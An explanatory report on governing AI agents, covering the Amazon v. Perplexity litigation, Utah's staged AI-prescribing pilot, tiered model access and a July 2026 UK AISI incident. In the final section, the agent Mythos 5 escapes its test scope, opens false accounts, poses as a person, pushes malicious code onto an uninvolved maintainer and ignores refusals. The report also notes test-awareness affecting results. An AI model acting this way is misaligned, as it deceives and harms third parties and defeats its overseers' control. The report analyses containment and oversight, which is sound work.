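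This would solve the problem of speed but not of fake identities. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can create valid identifiers at almost no cost. The safeguard is the link to a human, and somebody still has to check that the human exists. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility of doing this with national digital wallets or the accounts people already use to sign in to other websites. Many organisations would then share the work of checking people, and agents could still create their own identifiers as quickly as they needed them.

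## Amazon v. Perplexity: who may refuse an agent entry

An agent that identifies itself can build a reputation, but it also becomes easy to block. Amazon had told Perplexity, an AI search company, to keep the company's agents out of Amazon's store, but Perplexity would not identify the shopping agent in its Comet browser to Amazon. Amazon sued in November 2025. The central question is whether a site owner can use hacking law to exclude an agent that a customer has sent.

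### How the dispute began

The companies had clashed over an earlier product. In November 2024, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" tool placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, according to Retail Insight Network's summary of the complaint. In its cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) complained that customers could have trouble returning products bought this way, and wrote that Perplexity had agreed to keep AI agents out of the store until the companies reached terms.

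The Assistant, the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, shops in the customer's own logged-in account. Amazon noticed it in August 2025. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) says Amazon had warned Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products would not be authorised. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant its own user-agent string, the name that a browser sends with each request, because Amazon could have used it to identify and block the agent. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome instead.

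Amazon then blocked Comet by its digital fingerprint, the technical details that distinguish one browser from another. Perplexity responded with a software update that evaded the block, according to *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Amazon sent its letter on 31 October and sued four days later.

Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site. Amazon argued that Perplexity had broken both rules, and that Amazon could not tell the Assistant's activity from a person's. In its complaint, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon compared Perplexity to a trespasser who uses "code rather than a lockpick".

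Perplexity replied that only its users had entered Amazon's store and that the Assistant did what they asked. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity also called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling.

Neither argument settles the matter alone. Customers have permission to use their own accounts, but that may not entitle them to extend the permission to anyone they choose. A shop can turn away a customer's friend who arrives with the customer's shopping list. On the other hand, customers already use browsers that fill in their addresses and card numbers, and few people would say that the browser's maker needs the shop's consent.

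### The district court: Amazon's permission counts

Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute. To win under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond its authorisation, and obtained information. It also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the lawsuit continues. Perplexity had its users' permission to enter their accounts, but The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit* reports that she concluded this did not necessarily amount to permission from Amazon.

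Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier appeals court decision. Power Ventures brought people's social media accounts together in one place. It kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable even though the account holders had consented. The Comet case is closely similar, since Amazon had also clearly refused and Perplexity had also carried on.

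The injunction never took effect. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, suspended it on 17 March while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

In a brief described in the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union argued that Amazon's reading of the CFAA would discourage public-interest journalism and research. Their concern is reasonable, because the CFAA is also a criminal law. If ignoring a website's refusal counted as hacking, a company could threaten reporters who used automated tools to study its prices.

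### The appeals court: the user enters

The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that this was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The ruling depended heavily on how Comet works. Suppose a customer asks the Assistant to buy batteries:

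1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers work out what to do next, such as opening a particular product, and send an instruction back.
4. The browser on the customer's computer carries out the instruction, and the cycle repeats.

According to this account, which the court took largely from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Judge Milan Smith, writing for the panel, concluded that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The Assistant could not have entered them either, because the CFAA applies to people and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", which left the user as the one who entered. The claim under California's law failed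 for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly.

The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It feared that a ruling for Amazon could expose customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity enter. Smith added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

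The weak point in this reasoning is that calling the Assistant a tool does not establish who controls it. The customer chooses a task, and software on Perplexity's servers determines the steps for completing it. The court treated the customer as the one in control, partly because the requests came from the customer's computer. A company could therefore change its legal position by moving the browser from its own servers to its customers' computers, even if the agent made the same purchases and mistakes. The browser's location is a poor guide to a site owner's risk from mistaken purchases.

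Chesney had asked whose permission counted. The appeals court found that Perplexity was not the one who had entered, so it did not need to decide whether Perplexity had permission. The ruling therefore did not establish that an agent inherits its user's right of access.

The court stressed that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It left open claims under other laws and, in a footnote, preserved Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service. The court ruled only on Comet's design and the evidence before it, so *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) is too broad in summarising the result to mean that no statute lets retailers bar agent traffic.

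In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users too, since the court identified them as the ones accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon has a commercial reason not to sue its customers, but it could close their accounts.

### From hacking law to contract

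Amazon asked the court to rehear the case. It argued that AI agents could take "rogue actions" and that site owners were "best positioned" to guard against them, according to MLex (2026). The court refused on 10 September.

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that server evidence contradicts. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's, the basis of the August ruling would no longer hold. The case remains in the lower court, and the rulings so far have concerned only the temporary ban.

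Amazon has also blocked an agent without going to court. On the evening of 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, whose users saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's terms. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords. Both statements could be true, because Meta can store a password in a system that the AI model uses without reading it, though customers would still have to trust Meta to keep the password safe.

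Muse may also be in a weaker legal position than Comet. It runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), so its requests reach Amazon from Meta's machines rather than the customer's. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that run agents to avoid this kind of direct connection.

Site owners can therefore still refuse agents, and the August ruling does not require Amazon to serve pages to Comet or Muse. But when its technical block fails, Amazon can no longer threaten to use hacking law, at least against agents built like Comet. Amazon knew which company to sue but could not rely on the law it had chosen. The FAA has almost the opposite problem, because it has clear legal power over a drone flown without permission but often cannot find the operator.

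### Why an agent would hide

Amazon has given agents little reason to identify themselves. Modern Retail (2025) reported in November that Amazon had added a rule blocking ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's page fetcher, and was working to block other agents from Google and OpenAI.

If a store refuses all agents, a shopping agent that announces itself fails every time. An agent that looks like an ordinary browser may succeed until the store detects it and refuses it too. Hiding exposes the agent service to the risk of a lawsuit and a damaged reputation, but the August ruling reduced the legal risk for agents that work through the customer's computer. Signed requests do not help here, because a service that expects a refusal can leave its requests unsigned.

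An agent that passes as a person can harm both the store and the customer. If a purchase goes wrong, the store cannot tell whether the customer or the agent made the mistake. And a customer who sends a carefully tested agent gets no benefit from its record.

A rule that agents must identify themselves works poorly when the site owner intends to exclude them as soon as they comply. Drone operators do not face this dilemma, because Remote ID is compulsory and they do not lose access by broadcasting it. Amazon could create a similar incentive by letting identified agents do something that hidden ones may not, such as fill a basket for the customer to approve.

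The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether an agent has a legal duty to identify itself to a website. Amazon invoked a duty that comes from its own terms. The disclosure duty in the European Union's AI Act is owed to people, so it would not necessarily require an agent to identify itself to a website's server.

### When the site owner is also a competitor

Amazon has good reasons to be careful about software that can spend its customers' money. It also has a commercial reason to keep rival agents out. It earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, around a tenth of its revenue. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product may ignore sponsored products, and Amazon has complained that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages.

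Amazon also runs its own shopping agents. Its "Buy for Me" tool buys products from other retailers' websites, often without the retailers' knowledge, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. This is hard to reconcile with Amazon's public position on Muse that companies offering to buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Amazon's security concerns may still be valid, but given this inconsistency, outsiders cannot take its refusal of an agent as evidence that the agent is unsafe.

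In the airspace, Amazon has to ask the FAA for permission to fly delivery drones. The FAA does not deliver parcels, so it has no sales to protect by refusing. It must publish its proposed rules and consider comments on them. Those it regulates can challenge it in court, as John Taylor did when he persuaded a court to strike down the registration rule for model aircraft.

Perplexity had no comparable procedure. There was no published safety test its agent could pass to earn access to customers' accounts, and no independent body to hear an appeal when Amazon refused. Perplexity could get authorised access only through a private agreement with Amazon, a competitor. Competition law might help in an extreme case, but US courts seldom require a company to do business with a rival.

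The FAA's procedures are sometimes unclear, as waiver applicants have complained. A refusal by the FAA also does more damage than one by Amazon, because it can close the whole national airspace to an operator, while Perplexity's customers can still shop on Amazon themselves. The smaller harm is probably reason enough to let the owner of a small shop refuse agents without explanation. The argument is weaker for Amazon, because an agent that cannot buy there is much less useful to its customers, and Amazon decides whether its own agents face the same restriction.

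## Staged permission for AI: Utah's prescribing pilot and tiered access to Claude

Two working schemes come closer to staged permission than anything Amazon offered Perplexity. Utah lets an AI prescribe acne treatments under supervision that loosens as results come in. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decides for itself who may use its strongest models and with which safeguards.

### An exemption for a prescribing AI

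Utah normally prohibits prescribing medicine without a licence, and it does not license AI. But under the Utah Code, a "regulatory mitigation agreement" lets a company use AI despite a rule that might otherwise prevent it. These agreements resemble the FAA's early drone exemptions. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, negotiates them, and the agency that regulates the field must also sign.

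Nolla Health began prescribing under such an agreement in October 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company 12 months from launch and covers only the service described in its proposal. Nolla must follow the safety protocol in that proposal, and all parties must sign any change. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm.

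The AI works from structured clinical data and photographs of the patient's face. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it can choose only among pre-approved creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The system must block the request or pass it to a person if the patient meets a "hard stop", such as being under 18, being pregnant or breastfeeding, or having severe acne.

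Accounts of the stages differ. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (*Becker's Hospital Review*, 2026) and ASCO AI in Oncology describe Nolla's pilot, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the model the state applies to such pilots.

| Stage | Press accounts of Nolla's pilot | The state's general description |
|---|---|---|
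| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| 2 | The AI prescribes alone, and a physician reviews its decisions daily, up to the 500th patient | Physicians review decisions weekly |
| 3 | A physician checks a weekly sample | Physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement |

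The more important difference is that in the press accounts a company moves to the next stage after a set number of patients, while the state also requires results. Physicians must have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI must not have missed a hard stop "across hundreds of cases". The company must then apply to advance. One hundred patients would hardly count as hundreds of cases, so either the press figures are minimums or Nolla's terms are looser than the state's general description.

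### When the pilot stops

A company in the programme must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The AI immediately loses its autonomy, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. A company that misses a benchmark stays at its current stage.

The state may also end an agreement at any time and for any reason. An earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, has a gentler procedure for lesser failures. Doctronic signed the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office can ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement is void and the ordinary licensing rules apply again.

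Utah can easily stop the prescribing pilot by withdrawing its permission, as the FAA can with a drone waiver, because the law otherwise forbids what the company is doing. The state does not have to prove that the AI is dangerous.

The state also promises to check more than the FAA did with its early exemption holders. Companies file monthly safety summaries, the office says it verifies the key figures, and outside auditors examine decision records with patients' identities removed. Nolla's pilot is only two months old, so it is too early to say whether Utah will keep that promise.

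### What 100 or 500 good results prove

Suppose the AI makes a harmful mistake with probability p for each patient, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no mistakes in n patients is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true error rate were higher than 3/n, a record with no mistakes would be less than 5% likely, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the error rate.

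| Cases in a row without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

An AI that harmed one patient in 500 would have an 82% chance of harming none of the first 100, so the first stage can be used to catch a bad system but not to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

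Showing that an error rate is no higher than one in a million would take 3 million patients without an error, which is more than Utah's adult population. With a single error, it would take about 4.7 million. Acne creams don't require that much certainty, since most mistakes would cause irritation or delay better treatment. Such certainty matters more for agents that handle millions of tasks. If 10 million people each gave Meta's agent, Muse, one task and 0.6% of the tasks went wrong, 60,000 tasks would fail.

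The record must also include patients who should trigger a hard stop, because only they provide evidence about missed hard stops. If five of the first 100 patients were pregnant and the AI caught all five, the true rate of missed pregnancies could still be as high as 45%. This figure comes from the exact formula, since the 3/n shortcut is too crude for so few cases. Testing with invented patients is easier. If the AI missed none of 300 realistic test cases, the bound for cases like those would be 1%. Utah has some of this in place, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires applicants to provide a demonstration version for the office to attack.

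Agreement with physicians is a looser standard than an absence of errors. An AI that disagreed with its reviewers on five of 100 patients would meet the 95% threshold, but with a sample that small, its true disagreement rate could be about 10%. Nolla reports more than 96% agreement in real cases. Some disagreements are harmless, as when two doctors would choose different creams for the same skin problem, and a physician who agrees with the AI can also be wrong. Counting the disagreements that would have changed a patient's outcome would be more informative.

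Evidence comes in more slowly in the last stage. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, two of them harmful, and physicians audit 10%, the audit has only a 19% chance of including at least one of the harmful ones that month. Patients' complaints may reveal some errors sooner, but a patient whose treatment does not work may assume the acne is stubborn rather than suspect the prescription.

The short list of drugs is therefore the pilot's most valuable safeguard. The AI cannot prescribe isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause serious birth defects, so nobody has to estimate how often it would prescribe the drug wrongly. Weight limits are a similar safeguard for drones.

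### Updates and new patients

The calculation assumes that the next patient resembles the previous ones and that the same system will treat them. If Nolla replaced its AI model after 500 patients, the new model would start with no record. Some of the old evidence would still apply, since an update might not change the drug list or the hard stops, but the formula does not measure how much. The company could run its 500 old cases through the new model and compare the answers. That would quickly expose large changes, but not mistakes on kinds of patient missing from the old cases.

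The patients can change as well. Early users of a prescribing app may be younger than later ones or have milder acne. If the early users were mostly light-skinned, the AI may have more trouble judging photographs of darker skin. Errors also tend to cluster, because a model that misreads one rash will probably misread similar ones. As a result, 500 patients may amount to fewer than 500 independent tests.

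Utah has already fixed part of this problem in one pilot. Doctronic could originally move all its drugs to the second phase after filling 250 prescriptions in total, so a group of medicines with only ten prescriptions could have advanced with the rest. Ten prescriptions with no errors leave an upper bound of 26% on the error rate. The state now requires 250 prescriptions within each group, which lowers the bound to 1.2% if none goes wrong. The office also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from Doctronic's list.

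### Who decides in Utah, and who can object

Nolla proposed its own limits, as the film companies did with the first drone exemptions. Outside clinicians and a working group of the state medical board review such proposals, and most applicants have to revise theirs several times. The office and the Division of Professional Licensing make the final decision.

A company that the state removes has little basis for an appeal. Under the provision, which FindLaw reproduces with an earlier section number as *Utah Code Title 13. Commerce and Trade § 13-72-302*, a participant has no expectation of a property right or licence. In US law, people usually need such a right before they can demand a hearing. The rule protects patients because a long appeal would not keep a doubtful system running, but companies have to trust officials to act fairly.

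The office consults the medical board but does not need its consent. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Patients keep their right to sue and can ask for a human physician at any time.

Utah also cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration, and whether it has that permission. The state replies that its pilots do not interfere with the agency's authority, which does not answer either question. The first drone exemptions did not raise this problem because the federal regulator itself granted them.

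### One model, two levels of access

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In an outside review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but was unsure how much the model helped in finding them.

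Anthropic widened access on 9 June by launching Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). By November, the company had made the two levels of access explicit. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

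For users, Fable is much like the general permission in Part 107, and Mythos is like a waiver. This arrangement suits knowledge that has both good and bad uses. A hospital's security team and a criminal may ask the same question about a flaw, so the model's answer has to depend partly on who is asking.

Because everyone is using the same model, a person who gets past Fable's safeguards may reach abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for approved organisations. A long clean record would not prove that the safeguards work. The 3/n rule works for patients because they generally don't search for a photograph that will make the AI fail. Attackers reword a request until something works, so 3 million harmless conversations would be very little evidence that the safeguards will stop the next determined attempt.

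Anthropic has since tightened the conditions for new models. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improve. The pause is likely to cost Anthropic sales, which suggests that the concern is real. But the lost sales also give the company a reason to end the pause early, and Anthropic itself will judge whether the filters are good enough.

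An organisation that Anthropic turns down for Mythos has no regulator to appeal to. It can apply to another developer, which gives it some protection if the refusal was unfair but also lets it get around a justified refusal. If Anthropic withholds one of its own models, agents built on that model cannot appear anywhere online, whereas a website can only keep agents off its own pages.

Access levels control who uses a model and what help they can get from it. They give much weaker control over what an agent does once an approved user sets it to work, as a UK government test of Mythos 5 showed in July 2026.

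### Certificates for autonomy

Another approach is to limit how much an agent may do without a person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. Applied to booking a holiday, they would look roughly like this:

| Level | The user's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the trip and asks the agent to look up fares |
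| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan together, and either can take over a task |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user about preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent arranges everything but asks before it pays |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books the trip, while the user can watch and stop it |

An agent's level is separate from its ability, because a developer can build a very capable agent that asks permission at every step or a poor one that never asks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify agents, discusses this distinction and concludes that capability tests are insufficient. Evaluators should also measure how much involvement an agent requests from its user.

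Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification (its model, prompts and tools) and its environment. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before dealing with the agent. Anyone who changed the model or added a payment tool would presumably need a new certificate. This is the right way to handle updates, but it could be expensive for products that change every week.

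The environment matters as much as the level. If the reviewing physician counts as the user, Nolla's AI goes after the first stage from level 4 to level 5, the highest level. It is still far less dangerous than a level 3 agent with access to a company's bank account, because it can only choose from a few creams. A certificate that gave an agent's level without its tools and setting would mislead anyone who relied on it.

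An assessor would also need an agreed way to measure autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) found that the field had none, and warned that without autonomy levels, regulators may impose needless requirements on simple agents and supervise independent ones too lightly. Demand for certificates would also be a problem. Utah can require Nolla to stay at a stage because prescribing without permission is illegal, but a developer whose shopping agent needs no permission has little reason to pay for a certificate that restricts the agent, unless websites, insurers or customers insist on one.

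### Singapore's recommended limits

Singapore has published recommendations that a company can adopt without waiting for a certifying body. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to:

- give an agent only the tools and data that its task requires;
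- set out procedures for the agent to follow, instead of leaving every step to its judgement;
- give each agent an identity that leads back to a responsible person or department;
- require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting data or making a payment;
- be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline;
- introduce agents gradually and monitor them afterwards.

A small firm could apply most of this. An agent that handles refunds might start by drafting them for an employee to approve, then pay those under $20 by itself, and later those under $100. If the agent had paid 500 small refunds without a mistake, the firm could be fairly confident that the agent's error rate on similar refunds was below 0.6%. The firm would know much less about how the agent handles large refunds, which attract more fraud.

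The framework also warns that people come to trust automated systems too readily, and advises organisations to check whether their human oversight works. This applies to Utah's physicians too, since a reviewer who has approved 99 sensible prescriptions may look less closely at the hundredth. The state could measure this by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

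Under Singapore's framework, each organisation sets its own limits and decides when to relax them. That is reasonable for an agent working inside one company, which will bear most of the harm from its mistakes. An agent that shops, posts or writes code on other people's sites can harm people who had no say in those limits.

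## The July 2026 UK test in which an AI agent used false accounts

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lost control of an agent in July 2026. During a hacking test, the agent, Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and used false accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI was a legitimate operator running an approved test, so the case shows that agents deceiving people without their operator's knowledge is a separate problem from operators hiding what they are doing.

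### What the agent did

UK AISI ran an exercise 122 times to measure how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August, AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It did not specifically tell the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought this necessary.

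XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run. The agent first tried permitted methods, which failed partly because its instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. It then guessed that the target network fetched software from GitHub, a site where developers share code. It looked for a project there to tamper with and chose one whose developers had nothing to do with the test.

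The agent got past GitHub's sign-up checks, opened an account, submitted the code and emailed the maintainers while posing as a person. An outside developer examined some of the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The agent then used another false identity to vouch for its own work. A maintainer refused the code, but the agent kept trying until it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

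AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Agents also broke the limits in some runs where the instructions were correct, so the faulty instructions do not fully explain these actions. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind.

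The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected traffic leaving through an anonymity network, and staff stopped every run within an hour. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the attack caused no real-world harm. The August report said, slightly more cautiously, that investigators had found no evidence of harm and that some actions had limited real-world effects. It also acknowledged that in several cases little besides human vigilance had kept the agent from succeeding.

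### Replaying the decision

AISI and Anthropic each replayed the episode in simulation and published their results on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's results. AISI resumed the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and changed the information the model had.

An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its earlier work because it can process only so much text at once. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to that summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the agent was on the real internet. The clarifications made no difference, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays that included all 16. The researchers counted preparing an attack, as well as carrying one out, as continuing.

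They then added a section telling the agent not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the prohibition clearly prevented more attacks than the evidence that the target was real. The prohibition might have worked better in the task instructions, where an operator would normally put it.

The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly about the situation. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they let it resume the task, it attacked anyway. An agent's answers about what would be wrong are therefore poor evidence of what it will do, and a certificate based on them would have little value.

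When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the same conclusion. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded completing tasks too strongly, but they didn't have the information about training to confirm it.

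Anthropic's replays appear at first to contradict AISI's. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays started from early points in the run. The figure dropped to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. When replays started from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of them, and in 5% when the edited record showed that the developers were real.

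The most likely explanation is timing. AISI resumed the run when the agent had already chosen its target and was about to act. Clarifications made that late had little effect in Anthropic's replays too, and Anthropic suggests that the model had built up a kind of "momentum". The two teams also edited different texts, so timing may not be the full explanation. This agent did not stop when the maintainers objected, so a site owner cannot rely on objections to stop an agent.

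### Newer models

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Developer | Simulated runs | Runs with attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
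| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5. In Anthropic's replays, none of the newer models, which included Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, started the attack more than 13% of the time. Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed. AISI is less sure, because the newer models more often wrote that they might be in a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently on a real website, and the existing results cannot show which explanation is right.

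The figure for OpenAI's models rose instead, from 0% to 7% to 32% over three releases. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the institute tested Astra before its public release. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked because it believed nobody real was involved, though the attacks still exceeded the limits of its task.

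The numbers also depend heavily on the scenario. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes another Anthropic assessment, in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with 0.3% attempting delivery in AISI's challenges. The two assessments measure different things, but a gap that large is a reason not to treat any one percentage as a model's general rate of misconduct.

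The July incident is even weaker evidence of how often agents misbehave. AISI had asked the models to hack, removed their filters and sometimes given them a task they could not complete within the rules. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. We therefore cannot infer how often an agent that books hotels would open a false account. But the incident does show that a capable agent can do so without anyone telling it to, which is reason enough to ask which safeguards would have worked against it.

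### Six measures against the same event

| Measure | Likely effect in July | Who has to make it work |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | Explained the event, perhaps sooner | The agent, or an operator that attaches the ID itself |
| Signed requests | Explained the web traffic, but not the emails | The operator |
| Identity checks when accounts are opened | Limited it | The website |
| Limits on what the operator's system may reach | Prevented it | The operator |
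| Closed test environment | Prevented it, unless the agent got out | The operator |
| Duty to report incidents | Explained it and helped others prevent a repeat | The operator and whoever receives the report |

**Agent IDs and signed requests.** The agent was pretending to be a person, so it had no reason to attach an ID that identified it as an AI agent, and its accounts would not have looked suspicious without one.

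AISI could have taken the choice away from the agent by sending all the agent's traffic through a gateway that signed every request. GitHub could then have linked the false accounts to AISI while the attack was under way. But the same gateway could also have refused to send some requests, which would have been more useful. And a signature from a government safety institute might have made a reviewer trust the code more.

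An ID would have added little afterwards, since AISI discovered the attack itself and told GitHub. Investigators would still have needed to know which run was responsible for each action, and an ID attached only to a GitHub account would have misled them once later agents started using that account.

**Identity checks.** GitHub had sign-up checks, but the agent evaded them. Stronger ones would probably have helped. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in AISI's simulations, the reason it gave was usually a practical obstacle, such as being unable to get an email account or pass GitHub's sign-up test. Opus 5 more often wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Obstacles therefore stopped some attacks that Mythos 5's own judgement did not, but a more capable model may overcome them.

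A check that tied each account to a verified person or a separate security device would have made the second false identity as hard to get as the first. It would not have stopped the emails, or the attempt in another run to log in to a real developer's account. It would also burden honest contributors who prefer not to give their names. GitHub could reduce that burden by applying the strictest checks only to accounts that propose changes to widely used software.

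**Limits on network access.** AISI's agents needed to download tools, but not to open accounts, send emails or propose changes to strangers' code. A network filter that allowed only the necessary downloads would have blocked the attack at its first step, whatever the agent believed about the maintainer. AISI already used such controls in all its other evaluations. In its August report, AISI concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

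The filter has to distinguish between uses of the same site. In an earlier test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a library that programmers download code from. A filter that approved PyPI as a source of tools without blocking uploads would still have allowed this.

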